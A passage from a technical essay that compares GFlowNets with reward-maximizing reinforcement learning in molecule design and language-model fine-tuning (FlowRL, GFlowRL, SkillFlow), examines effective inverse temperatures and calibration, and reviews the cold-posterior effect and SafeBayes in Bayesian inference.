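GFlowNets also tolerate higher exponents than some reinforcement learning algorithms. Cretu and colleagues report that values such as 64, which are common for GFlowNets, destabilized soft Q-learning. They attribute this to the algorithm estimating each action's value directly. Raised to the power 64, a reward of 0.9 becomes about 0.001 and a reward of 0.8 becomes less than a millionth. A GFlowNet loss compares logarithms, so the corresponding values are about −6.7 and −14.3. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that raising PPO's β above 4 did not help.

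### Exploring without changing the target

Researchers can also influence a search through the training loss, as the 2026 paper does with α-GFN. Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the temperature of reinforcement learning. A standard GFlowNet weights its forward and backward policies equally, whereas α-GFN multiplies every forward probability in the balance condition by α and every backward probability by 1 − α. Values above 0.5 make the policy concentrate on high-reward choices earlier in training, and values below 0.5 keep it exploring for longer.

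A short calculation shows what this does to the target. For a path of n steps to x, the condition becomes

α^n × Z × (product of P_F) = (1 − α)^n × R(x)^β × (product of P_B)

If every path to x has n steps, adding up the condition over those paths gives

P(x) proportional to R(x)^β × ((1 − α)/α)^n

When all objects take the same number of steps to build, as in the set task, the extra factor is the same for every object and cancels, so the exact solution is the original target at every α. Molecules vary in size, so a fixed α changes their target. At α = 0.9, each extra step divides a molecule's weight by 9.

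Because a fixed α may not reproduce the reward distribution, the paper moves α back towards 0.5 in a second stage of training. In its example schedule, α starts at 0.9 and ends at about 0.507. The remaining distortion is small, since a molecule that takes six more steps to build than another loses about 16% of its relative weight. Annealing α therefore nearly restores α-GFN's intended target, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network samples from that target.

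The results on large sets give reason to doubt that α-GFN and the baseline both sampled accurately. With trajectory balance at β = 1, α-GFN raised the number of successful sets from 0 to 592 and the average reward of the best 1,000 from 11,754 to 683,702. Both versions had a rank correlation of 0.996. All large sets have the same number of elements, so both versions had the same exact solution, and the average reward of the best 1,000 would not differ 58-fold if both sampled accurately. α-GFN probably sampled too sharply for at least part of the evaluation, although the baseline may also have been too flat.

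Accuracy fell noticeably in some other runs. On medium sets, α-GFN cut the correlation from 0.97 to 0.78 with the forward-looking version of subtrajectory balance, a loss that applies the balance condition to parts of paths. For molecules, the number of distinct high-scoring candidates rose from 16.0 to 39.2 with the forward-looking loss, but only from 38.4 to 40.2 with trajectory balance, which is well within the variation between runs.

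Valence Labs' *f-Trajectory Balance* describes another way to change exploration without changing the optimum. It replaces the squared error in trajectory balance with other convex functions of the gap between the model's log-probability and the target's. Some of these penalize the model heavily for missing a region that should have probability. Others let it concentrate sooner on good objects it has already found. Valence Labs got its best models by starting with a more exploratory loss and gradually moving to one that favors concentration. A team that needs the untempered distribution could therefore use the same approach at β = 1.

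### Reward maximizers on the same budget

Design teams often care most about how many evaluations a method needs. In the first GFlowNet paper, Bengio and colleagues compared a GFlowNet with MARS, a Markov chain method that repeatedly edits molecules, and PPO, the near-maximizer described above. They allowed each method the same number of molecule evaluations.

| Method | Best 10 after 1 million molecules | Best 1,000 after 1 million molecules | Diversity of best 1,000 |
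|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, β = 10 | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.56 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.41 |
| PPO, β = 4 | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.38 |

The GFlowNet's lead is small among the best 10 molecules and larger among the best 1,000. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 molecular frameworks with a score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

A second experiment evaluated molecules with docking software instead of the faster scoring network and allowed 1,800 evaluations. After each batch of 200 molecules, the researchers retrained the scoring network on the new results. The best 10 molecules averaged 8.83 for the GFlowNet and 8.27 for MARS. PPO's training diverged, so there is no comparison with the most relevant reward maximizer.

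Cretu and colleagues compare SynFlowNet with a stronger baseline, REINVENT, which pretrains a network to write molecules as text and then fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning. They cite PMO, a benchmark for efficient molecular optimization, as evidence that REINVENT needs fewer evaluations than many other methods. With 300,000 evaluations each on the sEH task, REINVENT reached an average reward of 0.91 and SynFlowNet 0.92. SynFlowNet's molecules were more diverse (0.79 against 0.68) and less similar to known drug-like compounds. A synthesis-planning program found routes for 95% of REINVENT's molecules but only 65% of SynFlowNet's. Adding ease of synthesis to SynFlowNet's reward raised its share to 93% and lowered its diversity to 0.75.

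The advantage did not carry over to KRAS, a protein involved in cancer:

| Method | Scaled docking score on KRAS | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.85 |
| SynFlowNet | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Block-based GFlowNet | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.88 |

Here the block-based GFlowNet scored highest and was the least diverse, while the reinforcement learning agent that had collapsed on sEH was the most diverse. So we can't predict how a method will trade off score against diversity just from knowing which method it is.

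Newer GFlowNets do better under a tighter limit on the number of molecules. Shen and colleagues allowed each method up to 64,000 molecules for each of 15 proteins, then averaged the docking scores of the 100 best molecules that were sufficiently different from one another. 3DSynthFlow scored −10.97 kcal/mol, RxnFlow −10.46 and SynNet, which uses a genetic algorithm, −8.12. Two versions of SynFlowNet scored −9.95 and −8.78. They differ by more than twice the gap between the top two methods, so a small lead in such comparisons may not mean that one method is better.

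SynNet came closer to SynFlowNet on a separate set of tasks. Cretu and colleagues report that SynFlowNet scored 0.862 to SynNet's 0.815 for one protein and 0.710 to SynNet's 0.719 for another, and that the two tied on drug-likeness.

Sequence design shows a similar pattern at a much lower exponent. In the antimicrobial protein experiment, each method generated 2,048 sequences. The best 100 from trajectory balance at β = 3 had an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The trajectory balance sequences also differed from one another by more than twice as many edits as the Soft Actor-Critic sequences did.

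GFlowNets can compete with reward maximizers on reward, and they usually produce more varied candidates. But the successful molecule models were trained to sample from strongly tempered targets, so their results support GFlowNets as search methods and provide little evidence of how well GFlowNets would sample at β = 1.

### Variety as insurance

Designers want variety because their scores are unreliable. The sEH scoring network has a mean squared error of 0.6, so its typical error is about 0.8 points. After a million molecules, the 10 best from the GFlowNet and the 10 best from PPO differed in score by only 0.2. Because this difference is smaller than the typical error, a chemist has little reason to rely on it and should test varied molecules that would not all fail for the same reason.

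A molecule can earn a high reward and still have obvious problems. When Bengio and colleagues rewarded molecules for how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water, the GFlowNet's molecules soon scored above 20 on a logarithmic scale where ibuprofen scores about 4, values they call biologically uninteresting. The block-based molecules in Cretu and colleagues' sEH comparison were predicted to bind strongly, but the synthesis-planning program found no way to make any of those it checked. Docking scores also tend to be better for large molecules, so Shen and colleagues limited molecule size and rewarded drug-likeness as well.

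Suppose the score has an 80% chance of being misleading for each molecular framework, independently of the others, and that a candidate fails if the score is misleading for its framework and succeeds otherwise. Ten candidates that share one framework have a 20% chance of including a success, compared with 89% for ten candidates on ten different frameworks. These chances are the same whether the sampler drew the first framework twice or twenty times as often as the second, as long as both reached the batch.

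In the sEH task, random construction gives a diversity of 0.77, higher than the GFlowNet's 0.56, but very poor rewards. Designers need several candidates that are both good and different, and a range of exponents can provide them. Calibration is much more demanding because every hypothesis must have the right probability relative to all the others. A sampler at β = 32 can therefore produce useful candidates for a chemist even when its probabilities are unusable.

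The high exponents used in molecule and sequence design are also weak evidence that a sampler would fail at β = 1 on a real posterior, because a likelihood, unlike a binding score, usually becomes more sharply peaked as data accumulate.

Shen and colleagues rank the generated molecules by docking score and keep the best 100 that are different enough from each other, so how often the model generated each molecule doesn't affect the final choice. A Scientist AI that averages over sampled theories would instead weight each theory by how often it was sampled.

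## Experiments with language models

A language model can act as a GFlowNet without any change to its structure. It builds a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its next-token probabilities are the forward policy. When the text is a chain of reasoning, the reward can be a prior times a likelihood, both of which the model can compute. The target distribution at β = 1 is then the posterior over chains of reasoning.

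### Sampling hidden reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, fine-tuned language models to sample from posteriors of this kind. One of their examples is a three-sentence story without its middle. It begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy one that is no longer hungry, and the missing sentence might be that she ate a mouse. The posterior probability of a middle sentence is proportional to

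P(middle | beginning) × P(ending | beginning, middle)

A language model can compute this product for any proposed middle. Sampling from the posterior is harder, because it requires computing, at every word of the middle, how likely each choice makes the ending. Hu and colleagues therefore use the product as a reward and train the model with a version of subtrajectory balance. The training paths come from the current model, a flattened version of it and a store of earlier samples.

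If the beginning is a question and the ending is its answer, the middle is the reasoning that connects them. For a new question, the trained model can draw several chains of reasoning and average the answers they lead to, much as a Scientist AI would average over theories. Using a model with 6 billion parameters and ten labelled examples, Hu and colleagues beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, they report outperforming both supervised fine-tuning and PPO by 63%. A sampler could achieve these gains in accuracy without matching the posterior closely.

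In their simplest experiment, Hu and colleagues knew the target distribution, so they could measure how closely the model matched it. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its outputs were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the target. PPO trained the model to produce valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because rewarding all valid numbers equally does not even out their probabilities. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 0.0000975. Hu and colleagues plotted 512,000 draws, and in a sample of that size even a perfect sampler would show a divergence of about 0.0000977, because chance makes the counts uneven. With about a hundred possible outputs, a language model can therefore match an untempered target about as closely as such a test can measure.

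Hu and colleagues also list tempered distributions among the possible targets, because the most probable continuations of a text are more likely to be fluent. These targets raise the probability of a whole continuation to a power β. The temperature setting of an ordinary chatbot sharpens the distribution over each token separately, which gives a different result. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, with one of six equally likely explanations, and "no" 40% of the time, always with the same explanation. At β = 2, sharpening each token's distribution raises the probability of "yes" to 69%, but sharpening the distribution over whole answers lowers it to 27%.

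### Training on stored answers

Reinforcement learning for language models usually alternates between generating answers and updating the model, so each stage waits for the other. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) runs the two stages at the same time. Several copies of the model keep generating answers and adding them to a shared store, while a separate machine trains on answers from the store. This works because trajectory balance can train on paths from almost any source.

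The target is the familiar prior × exp(β × score), but Bartoldson and colleagues avoid training a network to estimate Z. If the model matches the target exactly, then

β × score + log(reference probability) − log(model probability)

equals log Z for every answer to a question. Averaging this quantity over several answers gives an estimate of log Z, and the loss measures how far the individual values spread around their average. In the earlier example with three passing answers and one failing answer, an exact model at β = 1 gives 0.79 for all four. Before training, the model equals the reference, so a passing answer gives 1 and a failing one gives 0. With a pass rate of 70%, the average is 0.7.

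Bartoldson and colleagues tested the method on small models, one with about a billion parameters that solved grade-school mathematics problems and another that summarized online posts. They report training at least four times as fast as existing methods, with comparable or better performance. Their loss uses the full log-probability of each answer, so the exponent means exactly what it does in the formula. This was no longer the case in the larger experiments that followed.

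### The FlowRL loss

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) applies trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning and programming, and compares it mainly with GRPO, a widely used reward-maximizing method. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group average. It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

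The FlowRL derivation starts from a target proportional to exp(β × reward), which would give every text with the same reward the same probability, however strange the text. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by the reference model's probability to bring the prior back. Let π be the model in training, π_ref the reference model and r the reward. With only one construction path per text, the trajectory balance loss for an answer y to a question x is

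[log Z(x) + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − β × r(y)]²

Zhu and colleagues then make three changes. They replace r with r̂, the reward's distance from its group average in standard deviations, as GRPO does. They divide both log-probabilities by L, the number of tokens in the answer, because answers of up to 8,000 tokens caused exploding gradients. Finally, they multiply the loss by a weight w, which corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the model generated the answers. The result is

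w × [log Z(x) + (1/L) log π(y) − (1/L) log π_ref(y) − β × r̂(y)]²

A small network, which starts from random values, learns log Z(x) during training.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and averaged its accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem in six mathematics benchmarks. At their chosen setting of β = 15, FlowRL reached 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO, which both maximize reward, and 23.0% for the model before training. At β = 5, FlowRL reached 31.3%, below both GRPO and PPO.

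Raising β from 5 to 30 increased accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.9% to 69.0%, but lowered it on the AMC 2023 competition from 56.1% to 50.6%. Removing the weight w lowered the average from 35.6% to 26.7%, more than any change in β that the researchers tried.

### GFlowRL at larger scale

In the Microsoft Research paper *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the network for Z is the weak part of FlowRL. The language model is already extensively pretrained and needs only small changes, while the Z network has to learn from scratch in a few hundred steps. In a public log of a FlowRL run, they found gradient norms above a million in 55 of 421 steps.

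GFlowRL instead averages over the current group of answers, using nearly the same formula as Bartoldson and colleagues, but treats the average as a fixed number during each update. When Liu and colleagues minimized the spread directly, the 7B model barely improved on its starting accuracy. They also limit how much an answer's balance error can influence an update. Without this limit, the 7B model's average accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%.

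The tests on different values of β give these averages for the 7B model in mathematics:

| β | FlowRL | GFlowRL, 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 37.9% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| 8 | not tested | 38.2% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.7% |
| 15 | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| 30 | 35.1% | not tested |

For GFlowRL, β makes little difference. Two of the six benchmarks, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, have only 30 problems each, so a single problem can move the overall average by more than half a point. The averages at β = 1 and at the best setting differ by less than that.

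The main comparisons cover larger models and programming:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 74.5% | 75.8% | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 81.3% | 82.4% | did not converge | 83.4% |
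| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 32.8% | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Codeforces rating | 887 | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |

The largest GFlowRL run used 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, because Liu and colleagues had limited computing resources. Its lead of one percentage point is encouraging but small, and comes from benchmarks where the model already averaged 81%.

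The lead of more than eight points at 7B also needs some caution, because some of it may come from differences in settings. The results for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL match those in the FlowRL paper to two decimal places, so Liu and colleagues probably reused them. GFlowRL trained on 16 answers per question instead of 8, and its evaluation used different sampling settings.

At 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, compared with 1,936 for DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model with a variant of GRPO. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, while the reverse was true of only 2. Some of this gap may come from unfinished outputs rather than failure to find the right approach. DeepCoder failed all 16 attempts at one problem whose solution is a one-line formula, and its example output contained no runnable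 code.

### The effective inverse temperature

Dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the answer changes what β means, so the test at β = 1 does not show that a language model can perform well without tempering.

Liu and colleagues work out the consequence in a remark in their appendix. When the length-normalized loss is zero, the model's probability for an answer of L tokens is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(L × [β × r(y) − log Z])

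If all answers have the same length L, the factor containing Z is the same for each, and the target is prior × exp(Lβ × reward). The effective inverse temperature is therefore Lβ, which is 32,000 for answers of 4,000 tokens at the default β = 8. Relative to the prior, an answer that passes gains a factor of e^32,000 over one that fails.

With a pass/fail reward, this target is practically the reference model conditioned on success, the limit that Dymetman analysed. The same is true at every β in the GFlowRL test. For answers of 4,000 tokens, β settings from 1 to 15 correspond to effective values from 4,000 to 60,000. These all give almost exactly the same target distribution, so we would expect the flat accuracy. An effective value of 1 would require a β of 0.00025.

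GRPO's target is almost the same as GFlowRL's. Liu and colleagues list a KL penalty of zero for GRPO, which corresponds to an infinite β, so both methods aim to put all the probability on passing answers. The targets differ only in the relative probabilities of passing answers, which GRPO doesn't specify and GFlowRL takes from the prior. The accuracy gap between the methods is therefore weak evidence on whether a moderate β is better than a high one. It more likely comes from how they explore and update the model.

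When answers differ in length, as they normally do, the factor containing Z no longer cancels. Suppose the reference model gives two passing answers a probability of 5% each, and all other answers fail. One passing answer has 4,000 tokens and the other has 6,000. Conditioning on success should give each a probability of 50%, but solving the length-normalized equation gives about 29% for the shorter answer and 71% for the longer one. Liu and colleagues call this kind of distortion mild and accept it because it keeps training stable. It hardly matters for finding correct answers, since both pass, but a shift from 50% to 71% would be a large error in a posterior.

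FlowRL's rescaling of rewards changes the sharpness again. If four out of eight answers pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so rescaling turns the gap of 1 between passing and failing into a gap of 2. If only one passes, the gap becomes about 3. For answers of 4,000 tokens at β = 15, the effective inverse temperature is then 120,000 when four answers pass and about 180,000 when one does. This temperature also changes during training as the model's pass rate changes.

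These differences have little effect on a pass/fail target that is already close to its limit. They would matter more with graded rewards. If half of the answers score 0.90 and half score 0.91, rescaling turns the difference of 0.01 into 2, the same gap it produces between passes and failures when four answers pass and four fail.

Accuracy in FlowRL depended on β, plausibly because a larger β makes the reward term larger relative to the noise from the untrained Z network. GFlowRL removes that network, and its accuracy depends much less on β. If this explanation is right, β controls the strength of the training signal more than the shape of the final distribution.

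Results in the FlowRL paper also suggest that the models trained with FlowRL and GRPO both have sharply concentrated distributions. Zhu and colleagues tested these models and the original model at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, with 64 attempts per problem. At the higher temperature, accuracy fell from 23.0% to 18.2% for the original model, but only from 35.4% to 34.6% for FlowRL and from 32.8% to 32.4% for GRPO. Raising the sampling temperature has little effect on a model whose next-token probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, so the small drops are consistent with sharp distributions.

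### Do the models match their target?

Length normalization also makes it hard to tell from the loss whether a model has learned the right relative probabilities for passing answers. Suppose a model makes one passing answer of 4,000 tokens about 22,000 times too likely. The error in its log-probability is 10, and the ordinary trajectory balance loss squares this error to give 100. Length normalization divides the error by 4,000 before squaring it, which gives a loss of about 0.000006.

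The same factor weakens the guarantee from Lei and colleagues that an ordinary loss of at most 0.01 on every path limits the total variation distance to 18%. With length normalization at 4,000 tokens, the loss would have to stay below about 0.0000000006 for the same guarantee. A few hundred noisy updates can't be expected to reach that precision. Training gives the model a clear signal to produce answers that pass, but only a faint one to keep the prior's proportions among them.

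Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL uses its normalizing term by replacing the learned log Z with random numbers. At 7B, average accuracy was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the learned network. At 32B, it was 44.7% with random numbers and 48.4% with the learned network. The 32B result weakens their claim that the network contributes almost nothing, but each setup was run only once, so it is unclear how much of either difference is due to chance.

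Even the 7B result doesn't prove that FlowRL ignores its target, because a model could learn the correct distribution with a useless Z, at least in the simplified case where the answers come from the current model and have equal lengths. In that case, adding the same number to log Z for every answer leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term pushes all the answers' probabilities in the same direction, and these pushes cancel because probabilities must sum to 1. Random values of Z would make the updates noisier without changing their average.

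Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they could compare samples with the correct distribution. The target was artificial, made from three bell curves with separate centres in a 100-dimensional space. After 500 steps, a typical length for language-model fine-tuning, GRPO had concentrated on one of the three modes. FlowRL had missed all three, and its samples were still close to uniform whether or not random numbers replaced Z. GFlowRL spread its samples across several modes and came closest to the target.

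This test suggests that FlowRL's gains over GRPO on mathematics do not depend on matching a distribution accurately. The test also supports GFlowRL's design, but the target distribution has only three modes and includes no long texts, so a good fit does not establish that a 235-billion-parameter model assigns the right relative probabilities to its chains of reasoning.

### Diversity scores and probabilities

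Both papers cite diversity as evidence that their models cover more of the target. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model 16 solutions to the same AIME problem and asked it to rate the variety of approaches from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at least 14 solutions use essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means no approach appears more than three times. On this scale, Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

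The large difference fits the claim that reward maximizers settle on fewer methods. But a high score can be misleading if the aim is to sample from a posterior. Suppose 90% of the reference model's successful solutions to a problem use algebra. An exact sampler would keep that proportion, so there is a 79% chance that at least 14 of its 16 solutions would use algebra, which would give the set the lowest score. A model that used four approaches equally often would score much higher, even though it would match the posterior much less closely.

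The judge also rates every attempt, correct or not. FlowRL's models answered at most about a quarter of AIME problems correctly, so most of the approaches the judge counted led to wrong answers.

On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL leads GRPO by 4.7 points in average accuracy and by 4.0 points when only one of 16 attempts has to succeed. For GFlowRL, the leads are 5.9 and 5.7 points. Neither lead grows with the extra attempts, although we might expect it to if variety were the main source of the advantage. In this test, the GFlowNet-style models mainly solved problems more reliably.

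None of these scores measures calibration, which a researcher could test by comparing how often a model's samples agree on an answer with how often that answer is right. The training target does not ensure that these two rates match on new questions. During training, a program checks each answer, so the target can put nearly all its probability on reasoning that passes. On a new question the model has no such check, and the pass/fail target does not specify how to divide probability between answers that might be right. The posterior in Hu and colleagues' work has a similar limitation because it comes from the language model's own probabilities and inherits their errors.

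### Tempered rewards for agents

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also applies the approach to a system that acts over several turns. A supervising model completes tasks by choosing skills and actions, which a second, fixed model carries out. The stated target is the reward plus a small constant, all raised to the power β. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, including question answering, mathematics and programming.

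SkillFlow divides the entire balance error by the number of turns, which leaves the target unchanged because an error of zero stays zero. But SkillFlow also averages each action's log-probability over its tokens, which raises the effective exponent as it does in GFlowRL. If every action had 50 tokens, the effective exponent would be 50β.

The backward policy changes the target further. Each state in SkillFlow has only one predecessor, so the backward probability should be 1. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to estimate how likely each action was, given its result. According to their balance condition, the model then samples in proportion to the tempered reward times these learned probabilities. Two action sequences with the same reward can therefore have different probabilities, even after perfect training. These estimates help show which steps mattered, but they make the sampling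 frequencies harder to interpret.

### Distance from the frontier

Liu and colleagues report a Codeforces rating of 2,048 for their 14B model, compared with 1,891 for o1 and 2,073 for o3-mini, two proprietary OpenAI models. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and o3-mini in early 2025, and both are well behind the leading models of October 2026.

The 235B experiment uses a model closer in size to modern commercial ones, but its benchmarks leave little room for improvement. GFlowRL scored 99.7% on AMC 2023, where GRPO already had 98.8%. Training also started from a finished Qwen3 model and ran for only 30 steps, so most of the model's ability came from earlier training. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for agents or for models that handle images as well as text.

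Most leading systems whose developers have described their training use reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini as examples, and describe the dominant algorithms as reward maximizers. Microsoft researchers are studying GFlowNet-style training, but in GFlowRL they applied it to other developers' open-weight models rather than to a Microsoft product.

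Kimi K1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a similar method that its developers reached differently. According to Zhu and colleagues, the developers penalized distance from a reference model and approximated the normalizing term with the average reward of a group of samples. Zhu and colleagues classify this as reward maximization. But maximizing reward with a KL penalty has the same solution as matching the tempered distribution, so the two approaches differ mostly in training method and the size of the penalty.

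## Evidence from Bayesian neural networks and reinforcement learning

Molecule designers use GFlowNets with high exponents, and FlowRL and GFlowRL train language models towards targets close to maximization. If sharpening also helps methods unrelated to GFlowNets, the benefit of a high β probably comes from the tasks and the models rather than from GFlowNet training. Evidence on this comes from Bayesian neural networks, where the theoretically recommended value is β = 1, and from reinforcement learning for language models, where developers mostly do not aim for a posterior.

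### The cold posterior effect

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over all possible settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has a single setting. It classifies an image by averaging the predictions of several networks drawn from this posterior.

The exact posterior should predict well if the prior and likelihood are sound. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it often predicts badly. They sampled networks with probability proportional to

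(prior × likelihood)^(1/T)

so that β = 1/T applies to the prior as well as to the likelihood. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold.

The main experiment used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Accuracy improved clearly once T fell below 1/10 and was still better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1. At T = 0.0001, each image counts 10,000 times, as if the training set contained 500 million images. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2, or β between about 5 and 100.

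Wenzel and colleagues present the gain as curves rather than a single number. For images, they compare against a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer, which correctly classified 92.2% of the test images. Averaging over the exact posterior did worse than this network, and averaging over the coldest posteriors did better.

Cooling also improved calibration. This is possible because the exponent changes how much weight each network gets without changing that network's predictions. Even if only one network remains, it can still give an image a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog. In the earlier three-theory example, by contrast, each theory was certain about the harm, so sharpening the weights sharpened the answer by the same amount.

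### Why the exact posterior might predict badly

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler was at fault. They generated artificial data from the prior and the model, so β = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler did perform best at β = 1, and it agreed closely with a slower method that they regard as the gold standard. On the real data, changing the number of images per training step did not remove the effect, and their analysis ruled out averaging over too few networks as the cause. The prior and the likelihood remain the main suspected causes.

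Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a normal prior, but a typical network drawn from this prior assigned most images to the same few classes, regardless of content. When they made the prior wider or narrower, cold posteriors still predicted better than the posterior at temperature 1. This advantage was greater in larger networks.

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites work on other possible causes, including data augmentation, curated labels and underfitting. Data augmentation means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. A flipped copy adds some information, but less than a new photograph would, so it is unclear how many observations each image should count as. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identifies augmentation as the key factor. Without it, the effect disappeared, and Bayesian networks at T = 1 beat both SGD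 and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

This is strong evidence against a general need for cold posteriors, because it includes the same two tasks. But Wenzel and colleagues also found a cold optimum for their film-review network, which had no augmentation, and for a version of ResNet without augmentation, although they call the ResNet experiment slightly inconclusive.

Curated labels could make a higher exponent on the likelihood correct. Suppose the makers of a dataset keep an image only if five people independently give it the same label. If each person would say "cat" with probability 0.9, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The likelihood of the label is then the standard model's likelihood raised to the fifth power, so the correct posterior for this dataset has β = 5 on the likelihood.

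"If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect" argues that the effect occurs only when the sampled networks underfit, meaning that they match the training data too loosely. This explanation overlaps with the others, because a poor prior or a likelihood that gives each label too little weight can cause underfitting. A higher β gives the training data more influence, which reduces the underfitting without correcting its cause.

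Work since 2025 has not settled on one cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of its actions in simple games, and found that scores were higher at lower temperatures. As its title suggests, it seeks the explanation in the prior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites findings that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that augmentation does not fully explain it.

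Cooling can also correct approximation error. A common approximation treats all the weights of a network as independent, which can make the averaged predictions too uncertain. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, in cases simple enough to solve exactly, a suitable cold temperature (β > 1) makes these predictions match those of the exact posterior (β = 1).

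A GFlowNet might need the same correction. In the first GFlowNet paper, a model trained at β = 10 behaved roughly as if its exponent were 5.8. If a model trained to sample from a posterior produced a distribution that was too flat in the same way, setting β somewhat above 1 could bring its samples closer to the posterior. A developer would need a problem with a known posterior to find that value, and the value might not suit a larger problem.

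The faults in the prior and the likelihood carry over to GFlowNets more directly, because even a perfectly trained GFlowNet reproduces them. But the cold posterior experiments measure average performance on ordinary images and reviews, so they are no evidence that a cold posterior over world theories would preserve an improbable theory that predicts a rare disaster.

### When the posterior should be flatter

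An exponent below 1 can also be necessary when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this with a curve-fitting problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The correct curve is therefore the flat line y = 0.

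The statistical model includes this line and gives it substantial prior probability. The model is wrong only in assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half of the points have none. Nevertheless, with 100 data points and polynomials up to degree 50, standard Bayesian inference produces a wiggly curve that predicts badly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior moves to more and more complicated curves as data accumulate. When they left out the points at (0, 0), the same method worked well.

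Their remedy puts an exponent on the likelihood and leaves the prior alone:

prior × likelihood^β

They call the exponent a learning rate and write it as η. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, learns the exponent from the data by measuring how well the posterior predicts each new point from the earlier ones. It set the exponent to about 0.4 in this example, so 100 observations counted as 40. In the earlier comparison of two hypotheses, where 100 observations favoured one by about 130,000 to 1, the same exponent would reduce the ratio to about 111 to 1. SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

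The right exponent also depends on the purpose. In this problem, standard Bayes did well when judged by the probability it gave to new data. It predicted the value of y badly, because a mixture of many curves can fit the uneven noise better than any single curve while giving a poor estimate of the average. Grünwald and van Ommen present their example to show what can happen, and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar trouble.

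*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) predicts from theory that, within one family of models, the best exponent can be above or below 1 depending on the strength of the prior. An experiment supported this using a Bayesian version of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce data like its training examples. The best exponent was above 1 with a narrow prior and below 1 with a wide one. So a developer can't infer from good performance at a high β in one model whether to raise or lower β in another.

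The result of Grünwald and van Ommen applies to any method that samples a posterior, including a GFlowNet, because the error is in the target distribution. It could matter for a Scientist AI that learns from documents. Suppose only 40 of 100 reports of an event are independent and the rest are copies. A likelihood that treats all 100 as independent overstates the evidence, and an exponent of about 0.4 would roughly correct it. If the three theories in the earlier example had equal priors, this exponent would raise the weight of the harm-predicting theory from 10% to 22%. A single exponent is a crude correction because some reports have many more copies than others. It would be better to model the copying in the likelihood and keep β at 1.

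### Sampling from a sharpened language model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether sharpening alone can match reinforcement learning. They took language models and sampled texts with probability proportional to

(probability of the whole text under the model)^4

They used no reward, additional training or program to check answers. Their exponent, α, plays the role of β. Like the tempered targets of Hu and colleagues, it sharpens the distribution over whole texts, unlike a chatbot's temperature setting, which acts on one token at a time.

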